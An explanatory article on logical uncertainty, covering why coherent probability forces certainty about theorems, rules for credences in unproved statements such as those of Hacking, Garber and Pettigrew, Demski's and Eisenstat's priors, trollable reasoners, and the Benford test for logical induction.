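# Logical uncertainty and how agents use it to reason about one another

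## Why can ordinary probability not express doubt about a theorem?

Logical uncertainty is doubt about what follows from things one already knows. The definition of π fixes every one of its digits, and methods exist for working them out, yet nobody can name the 10¹⁰⁰-th. Similarly, a programmer can read every line of a program and still not know what it will print. Empirical uncertainty is doubt about how the world is, such as doubt about tomorrow's weather or about which card is lying face down on a table. Standard probability theory handles the card well but cannot express doubt about the digit. In a paper announced in *New report* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty and that no satisfactory theory of it yet existed.

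Mathematicians have long had doubts of this kind. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about the distribution of the prime numbers in 1859, and generations of experts thought it was probably true but could not prove it. The Innovation Insights reported in *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) that a proof passed verification in November 2026. The proof did not change the axioms of mathematics, and a reasoner who accepted those axioms and obeyed the laws of probability exactly would already have been certain of the hypothesis in 1859.

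### From axioms to certainty

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The beliefs here are about sentences in a formal language, such as "the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π is 1". A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, so a machine can check the proof. A theorem is a sentence that has a proof.

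The usual axioms in this field are those of Peano arithmetic, or PA, a standard set for the natural numbers. They are strong enough to describe programs, which are finite lists of instructions that turn an input into an output. If a program stops and prints 7, the record of its run, written out step by step, amounts to a proof in PA that it prints 7. (Programs that run for ever are more awkward, since PA may contain no proof that they do.)

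Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives three rules for credences over such sentences, writing P(A) for the credence in A:

- A sentence true by logic alone has credence 1.
- Logically equivalent sentences have equal credence.
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Credences that obey these rules are called coherent. Each rule looks harmless and is hard to give up, but together they lead to certainty about theorems in a few steps.

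1. A contradiction has credence 0. Put a logical truth T in place of both A and B in the last rule, and it reads P(T) = P(T and T) + P(T and not T). The first two terms are both 1, so the third is 0.
2. If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). When A implies B, "A and not B" is a contradiction, so P(A) = P(A and B). But P(B) equals P(A and B) plus something that cannot be negative.
3. Now let A be all the axioms that some proof uses, joined by "and", and let B be the theorem at the end of it. A proof is finite, so A is a single sentence. Anyone who accepts the axioms gives A credence 1, and B's credence cannot be lower.

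Step 3 holds whether or not anybody has found the proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and a perfect Bayesian (someone whose beliefs follow the probability laws exactly) must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, its negation is a theorem, and the credence in the claim must be 0. The answer most people would give, 0.1, is wrong either way. Giving each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.1 is incoherent even though the credences add up to 1, because nine of the ten sentences contradict the axioms and a coherent reasoner has to know which nine.

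Yuan cites a theorem, probably due to the logician Haim Gaifman, that credences are coherent exactly when they come from a probability distribution over models of the axioms. A model is roughly a possible world in which all the axioms hold, and the credence in a sentence is the total probability of the worlds where it is true. A theorem is true in all of them, so a coherent reasoner must give it probability 1. The reasoner can be uncertain only about sentences that its axioms neither prove nor refute. For a reasoner that starts from PA, these include the consistency of PA (assuming PA is in fact consistent) but no statement about a particular digit of π.

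Coherence also makes proofs useless as evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the credence in A after learning B is P(A and B) divided by P(B), which equals P(A) when B is a theorem. Yet mathematicians change their minds on learning theorems, often in a way that looks Bayesian. In a comment on Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield describes someone who has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50% sure it is right. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring, as any correct formula must. Suppose the person's prior credence that the formula is wrong but passes this test is 0.1. The prior credence that it passes is then 0.6, so learning that it does should raise confidence in the formula to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. This reasoning is sensible but incoherent, because algebra settles both whether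 the formula is right and whether it passes, and a coherent reasoner would already have credence 0 or 1 in each.

Logical omniscience is the assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Probability theorists saw early on that they were making this assumption. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the recognition back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Leonard Savage (1972) lists things a person might be uncertain about, including whether an egg is rotten and the complete decimal expansion of π. He calls π "a little anomalous" because a person could in principle find out anything about it by thinking hard enough. In a footnote he accepts that his idealised person cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematics, and he doubts that a truly formal theory of the probability of conjectures is possible.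 Bruno de Finetti, another leading advocate of personal probability, seemed to him more optimistic.

The classic argument for coherence is that incoherent credences expose a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the person regards as individually fair but that together guarantee a loss. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, repeats an objection from the philosopher Ellery Eells that a bookie needs only to know one logical fact that the reasoner does not. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 that a certain binary digit of π is 1, and so pays 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is. A bookie who has computed the digit and found a 0 wins 50 cents in every possible world. The argument implies that the buyer is irrational, but the buyer has only done less arithmetic than the bookie, and it is strange to call that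 irrational when the arithmetic is out of the buyer's reach. Several authors have proposed relaxing coherence rather than dropping it, for instance by enforcing P(A) ≤ P(B) only once somebody has proved that A implies B.

### A bet on a digit of π

The problem with assuming omniscience is easiest to see in a decision. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe an agent choosing between two options. One pays 0.6 for certain, and the other pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π. A coherent agent must value the second option at exactly 0 or exactly 1, so under Bayesian decision theory it should compute the digit, take the second option if the digit is 1, and take the 0.6 otherwise.

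Nobody can follow that advice. The record for π is 314 trillion decimal digits, according to the list on Alexander Yee's *y-cruncher* website. The computation ran constantly for nearly 110 days on one server, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026). That record equals about 10¹⁵ binary digits, and the digit in the bet lies some 10⁸⁵ times further out. Some formulas give a binary digit of π without computing all the earlier ones, but the work still grows at least in proportion to how far out the digit is.

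A bounded agent, one with limited time and memory, can reason differently. It knows of no pattern in the remote digits, so its credence that this one is 1 is 0.5. It therefore values the bet at 0.5 and takes the 0.6 instead. Oesterheld and colleagues regard this as the rational choice, provided that the agent cannot predict such digits better than chance. This is an assumption, because they know of no result on whether anyone can guess the n-th digit better than chance in much less than n steps. A proof that π is normal would not settle the matter, because normality means only that every string of digits turns up as often in the long run as it would in a random sequence, and the bet is on a single digit. Whether π is normal was itself still an open question when Yuan wrote in 2016.

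Suppose an agent faces many such bets on different remote digits, about half of which are 1. It averages 0.6 if it always takes the 0.6, and 0.5 if it always bets on the digit. If it could compute each digit for free, it would collect 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half, for an average of 0.8. The computation is therefore worth 0.2 per bet, and the agent shouldn't do it if it costs more than that. Savage similarly complained in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967) that someone who had to risk money on a remote digit of π could comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. Remote digits of π have been the standard example ever since.

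### Telling logical from empirical uncertainty

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty using a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer who knows the algorithm can be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss the observer did not see, and no amount of thought will reveal how the coin landed. The observer can also be unsure because the computer is working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. In that case, thinking can reduce the uncertainty without any new observation of the world.

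Most real doubts combine uncertainty about empirical facts with uncertainty about mathematical ones. Suppose a machine tosses a coin out of sight, prints the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π on heads, and prints 1 on tails. A bounded observer should have credence ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾ that it prints 1. Seeing the coin would change this to ½ (heads) or 1 (tails), and computing the digit would change it to ½ (if the digit is 0) or 1 (if it is 1). Both doubts enter the sum in the same way, and their contributions cannot be separated given only the total of ¾. But a coherent observer who has not seen the coin can never have credence ¾. Its credence must be ½ if the digit is 0 and 1 if the digit is 1, even though nobody has computed the digit.

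*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example of an agent that could have only empirical doubts. Alexei is a video-game player who can hold the whole game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what every sequence of button presses would do. He can do this because he is outside the game and bigger than it. Another character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, let alone work out all its consequences.

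### An opponent's move as a logical fact

Suppose Emmy is playing a game against another agent, a computer program whose code she has. What the program does on a given input is a logical fact, like a digit of π. If she also knows the input, she needs no further evidence to predict what the program will do, only enough time to work it out.

A player may not have time to simulate her opponent. With one second on a laptop, for example, she cannot reproduce an hour's search by a data centre. The opponent may also be simulating her, a problem specific to games that a faster computer does not solve. If each program begins by simulating the other, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on forever, so neither ever moves.

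Assuming that agents are logically omniscient does not solve the problem either. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that this assumption leads to contradictions, much like the liar's paradox, when an agent's environment can contain descriptions of the agent, as it does when other players reason about the agent. Suppose two programs each pick 0 or 1, and the first wins if the picks match while the second wins if they differ. Both are deterministic, choose whatever wins, and know every logical fact, including each other's pick. Whatever they pick, one of them has knowingly chosen to lose, which contradicts the assumption that both choose whatever wins, so no such pair of programs can exist. Game theorists usually avoid this problem by letting each player toss a coin. This works because neither player can compute how the other's coin will land, which gives each of them empirical uncertainty about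 the other's pick.

The best-known game for studying such players is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the row player's payoffs, and the game is symmetric.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Suppose first that neither player can observe anything about the other. If the opponent cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the opponent defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so game theorists say it dominates. The player's credence p that the opponent will cooperate doesn't change this, because cooperating has an expected value of 3p and defecting has an expected value of 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always higher by 1 + p. Two players who both reason this way get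 1 each, though they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

The calculation uses the same p for both actions. That is reasonable when the opponent's move is independent of the player's own, as with two strangers in separate rooms, but it may not be when the players are programs that can read each other. In the extreme case, the players are two copies of one deterministic program. Given the same input, they must make the same move, so they get either 3 each or 1 each. Demski and Garrabrant count this version, the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, among the contentious problems of decision theory. They write that whether a copy should choose as though it controlled both players depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

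## What rules should beliefs about unproved statements obey?

Coherence forbids a credence of 0.5 that a remote binary digit of π is 1. It also forbids being 90% sure that the digit is 1 and 90% sure that it is 0, which is an easy mistake to spot. Better rules would still forbid that mistake but allow the credence of 0.5.

Philosophers have mostly looked for such rules by weakening coherence. Many logicians and computer scientists have instead kept coherence as an ideal and asked how close a program can get to it.

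### Implications that a person has recognised

Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) weakened coherence by changing which possible worlds count. According to the Dutch book argument, credences are irrational if they lead to a loss in every possible world, which normally means every logically possible world. Hacking instead counted every world that is personally possible, meaning that the person has not yet ruled it out by observation, reasoning or any other route. If a buyer has not computed a certain digit of π, a world where it is 0 and a world where it is 1 are both personally possible. A bookie who has computed the digit can still take the buyer's money, but the bet does not lose in every world the buyer has left open, so it does not show that the buyer is irrational.

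Under Hacking's rule, an implication constrains a person's credences only once they recognise it. Until then, P(A) may exceed P(B) even though A implies B. Recognising the implication rules out every world where A is true and B is false, so P(A) ≤ P(B). The rule also forbids the mistake above, since anyone who understands the question knows that a digit cannot be both 0 and 1.

*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) shows how the ordinary laws of probability come to apply one at a time as a person learns logical facts. Take three sentences A, B and C, where C is the sentence "A or B". For someone who has not noticed this, there are eight personally possible worlds, one for each way of making the three sentences true or false, and any credences are acceptable. They may even think C less likely than A. Once they notice what C means, they rule out four of the worlds, and their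 credence in C must be at least as high as their credence in each of A and B, and no higher than the sum of the two. If they then learn that A and B are incompatible, their credence in C must equal that sum.

### Old evidence for a new theory

The problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour described in 1980, is a harder test for such rules. Astronomers had known for decades that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for the extra shift, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. Let H be Einstein's theory and E the extra shift. Physicists were already certain of E, so updating on it by Bayes' rule leaves P(H) unchanged, just as updating on a theorem does for a coherent reasoner. Bayes' rule therefore seems to imply that evidence everyone already has cannot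 support a new theory.

The natural reply is that physicists did learn something new, namely that H implies E. This implication is mathematical, so a coherent reasoner would have known it as soon as anyone proposed H. Hacking's rule allows a physicist not to know it, but does not explain why discovering it should raise confidence in H. The discovery rules out only the worlds where H is true and E is false, and a physicist who is certain of E already gives those worlds credence 0, so the physicist's credence in H stays the same.

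Daniel Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, also points out that coherence alone doesn't determine how a person should revise their probabilities after discovering an implication. Suppose E is still uncertain, P(H) is 0.4 and P(H and E) is 0.3. Once the person sees that H implies E, the two numbers must be equal. The person could lower P(H) to 0.3, raise P(H and E) to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5, and coherence gives no reason to prefer any of these.

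Garber's solution was to give the implication its own credence. He treats "H implies E" as an atomic sentence, L, so the probability laws apply to it as a single unit, regardless of its internal structure. A reasoner can then have any credence in L while obeying all the laws for "and", "or" and "not". To make L behave something like an implication, Garber adds the condition that P(E | H and L) = 1, so anyone sure of both H and L must be sure of E. A reasoner who finds a proof of L conditions on it just as they would on an observation.

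Garber gives a numerical example in which E is certain and H and L each have credence 0.4:

| | H implies E | H does not imply E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| H is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Discovering the implication removes the column in which it fails, so the credence in H rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, even though the evidence is old.

The rise depends on the 0.3 credence in "H and L", which Garber's rules do not require. With the same totals, that credence could be anything from 0 to 0.4. At 0.16, H and L are independent and the discovery leaves the credence in H unchanged. At 0.1, the discovery lowers it to 0.25. Garber proved that whatever intermediate credences someone has in H and in L, there are ways of filling in the table that make the discovery support H. This shows that old evidence can support a theory, but not that it should have done so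 in Mercury's case. Garber accepted that historians would have to check whether the scientists had suitable priors, and said his belief that they did was only an intuition.

Garber defended treating "A implies B" as an atomic sentence by comparing Bayesian theory to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter to the problem at hand. The alternative, a scientific robot with one language for everything, would have to know all of logic. Without further conditions, Garber's rules allow a reasoner to be certain that A implies B and that B implies C, yet doubt that A implies C. They are also too strict, because they require certainty about every tautology, a sentence that is true by virtue of its "and"s, "or"s and "not"s alone. Pettigrew describes a logic student who has just learned about truth tables and is unsure of Peirce's law, "if (if (if p then q)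 then p) then p", until she fills in the last row. She seems perfectly rational, but her uncertainty violates Garber's rules, though not Hacking's.

Glymour, who had seen an early version of Garber's argument, agreed that discovering a logical connection was what mattered, but thought the effect on anyone's degree of belief was the least interesting part. Others have since extended Garber's approach to cases where the theory explains the evidence without strictly implying it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these extensions are either unsound or poorly motivated. In *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, Fleisher instead drops the assumption that a person has a single body of beliefs, and treats the mind as a set of fragments that do not share all their information.

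### Learning without a sentence to learn

Pettigrew combines the two approaches. He agrees with Garber that a physicist needs a separate sentence, L, for "H implies E", since ruling out worlds alone does nothing when E is old evidence. But a beginner could have a credence in L without yet understanding what "implies" means. To learn its meaning, she has to rule out the world in which H and L are true and E is false. She cannot do this by conditioning on H, E or L, because none of them is false only in that world. A reasoner may therefore have to learn Garber's condition, and she can do so only by ruling out a world directly.

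Pettigrew's rule for such cases is superconditioning. The reasoner distributes probability over the personally possible worlds so that the totals match her existing credences, removes the worlds she has just ruled out, and scales up the rest. Suppose her credences are 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B". Only one distribution matches these: 2/12 for both being true, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. If she learns that A and B cannot both be true, she removes the 2/12 and divides the other three probabilities by 10/12. Her credences become 0.1 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.7 in "A or B". In larger cases several distributions may fit her credences, and the rule allows any of them. Pettigrew proves that anyone who plans to update in some other way is open to a set of bets that loses money in every personally possible world.

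### What to believe before a proof arrives

The main objection to all these rules is that they permit too much. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that relaxing coherence until someone proves an implication doesn't settle what probabilities to assign before then. Credences of 0.5, 0.001 and 0.999 that the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π is 1 all satisfy the rules of Hacking, Garber and Pettigrew. Under the same rules, a player who has her opponent's program but has not worked out what it will do may be as confident as she likes that it will cooperate.

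The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci suspected that a rule like Hacking's requires nothing, because any sentence might be false in some world that somebody hasn't ruled out. Pettigrew answers that each person must be certain of some sentences, even if there is no sentence that everyone must be certain of. For example, a logic teacher who has derived a law many times has ruled out every world where it fails, and would be irrational to doubt it.

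The other worry is that the rules excuse laziness, since people who never reason never recognise any implications. To address this, Pettigrew uses a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. If getting information uses no resources, a person should expect to decide at least as well with it as without it, and strictly better if it might change the decision. If getting it does use resources, the person should get it whenever the expected gain outweighs the resources used. The same applies to logical information, so a mind that could reason instantly and without using resources would have to be logically omniscient, though it could still be ignorant of facts that take resources to observe.

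A reasoner can use this to decide when to think, but the calculation depends on the credences in question. In the earlier bet between a sure 0.6 and the value of a digit of π, computing the digit was worth 0.2 to an agent whose credence that it is 1 was 0.5. An agent that started, for no reason, with credence 0.99 would expect 0.99 from betting on the digit straight away and 0.996 from computing it first. Computing would be worth only 0.006, so the agent would have little reason to check. Good's theorem therefore can't make up for bad initial credences, and it doesn't help with a digit that nobody can compute.

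Garrabrant and colleagues list several further demands that people have made of good reasoners, and weakened coherence guarantees none of them. If no efficient method can predict the decimal digits of π, a reasoner's credence that a distant digit is a 7 should be about 0.1, because similar claims are true about a tenth of the time. About 80% of the sentences to which a reasoner gives credence 0.8 should turn out to be true. Extreme credences should rest on proofs.

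One way to fill the gap is to spread the initial credence over an explicit list of possibilities. *On Learning to Prove* (Huang 2019) does this with normal forms devised by the logician Jaakko Hintikka, which describe a world by listing the kinds of individuals in it and how they relate to one another. Some of the descriptions are contradictory, though not obviously so, and a reasoner gives each of these some probability until it finds the contradiction. Logically equivalent sentences can therefore have different credences, as they should when the reasoner has not noticed the equivalence. Huang's possibilities work much like Hacking's personally possible worlds, but Huang also gives a procedure for writing them all down.

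The list is unmanageably long. With a single relation, "is less than", and descriptions that relate only two individuals at a time, there are 512 kinds of individual. Each kind either exists or doesn't, so there are 2⁵¹² possibilities, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Huang calls the analysis a thought experiment for this reason. A follow-up paper, *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang, 2020), has the same problem because it represents sentences as vectors in a space with one dimension for each possibility.

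### One distribution for all of arithmetic

The opposite approach is to keep coherence, define a single distribution over every sentence of arithmetic, and have bounded reasoners approximate it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted something similar for science. He thought a logic of evidence needed both a language rich enough for scientific hypotheses and probabilities that a computing machine could use. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that these aims conflict badly once the language includes arithmetic.

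Haim Gaifman proposed a natural condition on such a distribution in 1964. If some number has a property F, then F must turn up somewhere among 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the probability that some number has F should be the limit of the probabilities for longer and longer finite searches:

P(some n has F) = lim P(F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)) as n grows.

Coherence alone lets a reasoner doubt that PA is consistent, but the Gaifman condition requires certainty, even though Gödel showed that PA cannot prove its own consistency. PA is inconsistent if some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. Assuming PA is consistent, no number does, and PA can verify this for any particular number. The reasoner therefore assigns probability 0 to finding such a proof in any finite search, and by the Gaifman condition, the probability that PA is inconsistent is also 0.

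If a coherent distribution gives PA's theorems probability 1 and satisfies the Gaifman condition, it assigns every sentence of arithmetic probability 0 or 1.

1. A sentence that takes only a finite calculation to check, such as "17 is prime", has a proof in PA if it is true and a refutation if it is false. Its probability is 1 or 0 accordingly.
2. Now take "some n has F", where F is a property that a finite calculation can check. If the sentence is true, some particular number k has F. The probability of F(k) is 1, and so is that of the whole sentence. If the sentence is false, F(k) has probability 0 for every k. Every finite search then has probability 0, and so does the limit.
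3. "Every n has F" is the negation of "some n lacks F". Its probability is 1 minus that of a sentence covered by step 2, so this too is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.
4. The same argument works when F itself contains a "some" or an "every" that the earlier steps have already dealt with. Any sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one with a finite string of these at the front, so finitely many repetitions reach it.

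The distribution has collapsed into arithmetical truth, with probability 1 for every true sentence and 0 for every false one. (In the paper's own version, the printed additivity condition multiplies two probabilities that it should add. The printed proof also starts from sentences of the form "some n has F" and covers only the true ones, though step 2 fills the gap.)

No program can compute this distribution P, even with unlimited time to revise its guesses. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If a formula could define P, then "P(A) = 1" would pick them out, so P cannot be defined in arithmetic. Arithmetic can, however, define everything that programs compute and everything that their successive guesses settle on in the limit.

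Gaifman and Marc Snir, who set up distributions of this sort in 1982, knew about the problem. They were mainly interested in empirical claims and wanted arithmetic as background for expressing them. They called a distribution definable if arithmetic could define its values on simple empirical sentences, such as "the fiftieth bird is a white swan", since those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves out the sentences that motivated using a richer language. This definition is no use for logical uncertainty, where the reasoner is unsure about arithmetic itself.

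Deleting the Gaifman condition doesn't help either if every world still contains only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such worlds "some n has F" is true only when a particular number has F, and Mercier and colleagues prove that the Gaifman condition then follows from the other rules. Avoiding the condition requires allowing worlds that satisfy PA's axioms but contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. Logicians have long known that such worlds exist. In some of them, an extra number "encodes" a proof of 0 = 1, which is how a coherent reasoner can doubt that PA is consistent.

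### Provability in place of truth

Mercier and colleagues next require only that the distribution be consistent with what PA can prove. This is ordinary coherence with PA as the axioms, and a program can approach some of the distributions that satisfy it.

One way to build such a distribution is to go through all the sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order, accepting each sentence if it is consistent with PA and everything accepted so far, and otherwise accepting its negation. This produces a consistent theory that contains every sentence or its negation. The distribution gives probability 1 to the sentences in the theory and 0 to all others. No program can carry out this construction directly, because no program can always tell whether a sentence is consistent with PA. But a program can treat each sentence as consistent until it finds a contradiction, and then revise its choices. It revises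 its choice about any given sentence only finitely many times. The distribution is therefore limit-computable, meaning that the program's successive guesses approach it, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

A distribution that assigns only probabilities 0 and 1 leaves nothing to learn, so Mercier and colleagues start the construction from different empirical observations and take a weighted average of the resulting distributions. The same method works for arithmetic. One could start one theory from PA plus "PA is consistent" and another from PA plus "PA is inconsistent". Weighting each by ½ gives credence ½ to PA's consistency.

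Their main negative result is that no distribution of this kind is computable. If a program could calculate its probabilities to any accuracy, the program could also go through the sentences in order again and choose either each sentence or its negation, so that the sentences chosen so far always have a positive probability of all being true. At least one option always works, and the program can find one by calculating both probabilities more and more accurately until one is clearly above 0. The chosen sentences never contradict PA, because anything that PA refutes has probability 0. The program would therefore produce a complete and consistent theory containing PA, which is impossible by a later, stronger form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

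Lower bounds that improve over time would not help, because a lower bound on the probability of "not A" gives an upper bound on the probability of A. Good lower bounds for every sentence would therefore make the distribution computable after all. The speed at which the guesses converge cannot be known either, since a program could then run until its guess was close enough and stop. Mercier and colleagues conclude that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile", and that a limit-computable prior is as useless in practice as one that arithmetic cannot define. They contrast such a prior with statistical methods that are also exact only in the limit, but for which scientists often know how fast the error shrinks.

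That verdict seems right if the prior is meant to supply numbers someone can use today. But a limit-computable prior could still serve as a target if the guesses a program makes while approximating it were themselves sensible. Mercier and colleagues suggest looking for a middle ground, perhaps by allowing inconsistent worlds, or by requiring only that someone who has learned A and "A implies B" be sure of B. The second option is close to the condition Garber proposed in 1983.

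### Demski's prior

Abram Demski proposed a particularly simple limit-computable prior in 2012. It is defined by a random process that draws sentences forever, with short ones more likely than long ones, and keeps each sentence unless it contradicts the axioms and the sentences already kept. Every sentence or its negation is eventually kept, so the result is again a complete theory, built in a random order. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in this theory.

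The prior gives a probability above 0 to every sentence that the axioms do not refute, because that sentence might be the first one drawn. A sentence with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being drawn first has a probability of at least 0.001. The prior favours claims that are short to state. It also gives some probability to PA being inconsistent, so it does not satisfy the Gaifman condition.

Demski later modified the prior. According to *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, the original prior draws sentences, while the modified version draws programs that print lists of sentences, which may be infinite. PA has infinitely many axioms, which no finite list of arithmetical sentences can replace, but a short program can print them all. Drawing programs therefore lets the prior give some infinite lists a positive probability as a whole. Garrabrant and colleagues credit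 Demski with first formally stating the general requirement that any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list should have a probability above 0.

The prior is coherent in the limit, but a bounded reasoner has to act on its current approximation. At any given time, a program has found only some of the contradictions among the sentences it draws. Once it has computed a digit of π, it can discard the wrong answers, but nothing in the construction obviously steers its earlier estimates towards a probability of 0.1 for each possible value.

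### Swaying a reasoner with true theorems

A Bayesian might hope to avoid the limit by using a program that obeys the probability laws for "and", "or" and "not", which it can check by truth tables, and treats everything else in mathematics as something to discover. The program's credences are computable because it need not be certain of theorems it has not seen. Whenever somebody proves a theorem, the program conditions on it. This is roughly Garber's approach to learning, applied to all of mathematics.

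In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski proves that someone who chooses which theorems to prove to such a reasoner, and in what order, can prevent its credences from ever settling. For a wide variety of sentences, this person, the troll, can push the credence up or down as far as they like at any time without showing the reasoner anything false.

Suppose x is a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes, and the reasoner's credence in it is 0.5. To lower this, the troll looks for a theorem y that the reasoner has not seen and to which it gives only an even chance if x is true. Since y is a theorem, so is "x implies y". The troll presents this weaker theorem and keeps quiet about y itself. (The reasoner in this model conditions only on the statement of the theorem. If it read the proof, it might notice y.) Its credences beforehand are:

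| | y is true | y is false |
|---|---|---|
| x is true | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x is false | 0.5 in total | |

The new theorem rules out the case where x is true and y is false. The credence in x falls to 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, so the odds on x go from 1:1 to 1:2. Another theorem of this type takes the odds to 1:4, a credence of 0.2. The troll can then raise the credence again with theorems of the form "if x is false, then z", choosing each z so that the reasoner gives it an even chance if x is false. Each of these doubles the odds on x, so four of them take the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a credence of 0.8.

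The troll can always find a theorem to which the reasoner gives a chance of ½ or less if x is true. If there were none, the reasoner's credences given x would be above ½ for every theorem and below ½ for every sentence that PA refutes. A program could then use these credences to sort all sentences into two piles, with every theorem in one and every refutable sentence in the other, but logicians have proved that no program can do this. The same argument applies after each update, since the updated credences are still computable.

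A less powerful troll would be almost as effective. In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski points out that the theorems need not halve the odds each time. If each theorem cut the odds by only 10%, 22 theorems would still reduce them about tenfold. When x is a digit of π or the output of an opponent's program, the reasoner can end the swings by finishing the calculation itself, but it may have to act long before it finishes. An opponent who can choose which facts about her program to prove might exploit this.

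In Demski's original version, the reasoner conditions on a theorem being provable, and its credences must respect certain logical laws about provability. He later doubted, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, whether those requirements were a good model of bounded rationality. But he reports that the reasoner is just as vulnerable without them, if it conditions on the theorems directly.

Sam Eisenstat avoided this result by changing what the reasoner treats as evidence. *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents his prior, a modification of Demski's. The reasoner assumes that whoever shows it sentences draws them at random from a fixed distribution, skipping any that truth tables alone show to contradict earlier ones. It then conditions on having been shown a particular sentence at that point, not just on the sentence being true.

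The chance of drawing a sentence S is μ(S). Unless the sentences the troll has already shown rule out S, the reasoner thinks there is at least a μ(S) chance that S comes next, so its credence in S can't fall below μ(S). By the same reasoning, its credence can't rise above 1 − μ(not S) unless those sentences rule out "not S". If both chances are 0.01, the credence stays between 0.01 and 0.99 until the troll's sentences settle S. The reasoner checks only truth tables along the way, but its credences become fully coherent in the limit as long as it eventually sees every logical truth, whatever else it sees. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* examines how to draw programs instead of sentences here, as Demski's modified prior does.

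This protection is weak for most sentences because the chances μ(S) must add up to 1, as a reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a 2018 explanation of the prior, pointed out. At most a hundred sentences can have a chance of 0.01 or more, and a troll can still swing the credence in almost any other sentence from about 1% to about 99%. One could choose μ to protect a few important sentences, but not an infinite family, such as all the claims about what an opponent's program does on each possible input. Logical induction rules out endless swings differently, by treating credences as prices at which others can trade.

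## How does logical induction arrive at its probabilities?

Demski's prior guarantees little about a program's credences before the limit. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) instead fixed how long a program may run and asked what answer would be reasonable in that time.

### A test with a known answer

Their test concerns the first digits of some very large numbers. In arrow notation, 3↑3 means 3 to the power 3, and each extra arrow means repeating the previous operation. So 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit of 3↑↑↑3.

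All these numbers are powers of 3, and the powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law, under which the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For d = 1 that is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30103. Without enough time to work out the first digit of the n-th number, this frequency is the best available estimate of the probability that the digit is 1. A program passes the Benford test if it keeps to a time limit and its credence that the n-th number starts with a 1 approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows. The time limit can be enormous, but it corresponds to a fixed number of arrows, so the numbers in the test eventually exceed it.

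A program could pass the Benford test by having 0.30103 written into it, so the generalised test covers every sequence of provable or refutable claims that a quick program can pick out and whose pattern of true and false resembles tosses of a coin with some fixed bias p. In any subsequence that a quick program selects, the frequency of true claims among the first m must stay close to p. The permitted gap shrinks roughly as 1/√m, as it would for real coin tosses, and is wider for longer selecting programs. To pass, a program must assign probabilities that approach p on every such sequence. Nobody has proved that the Benford claims form such a sequence, but it is a natural conjecture.

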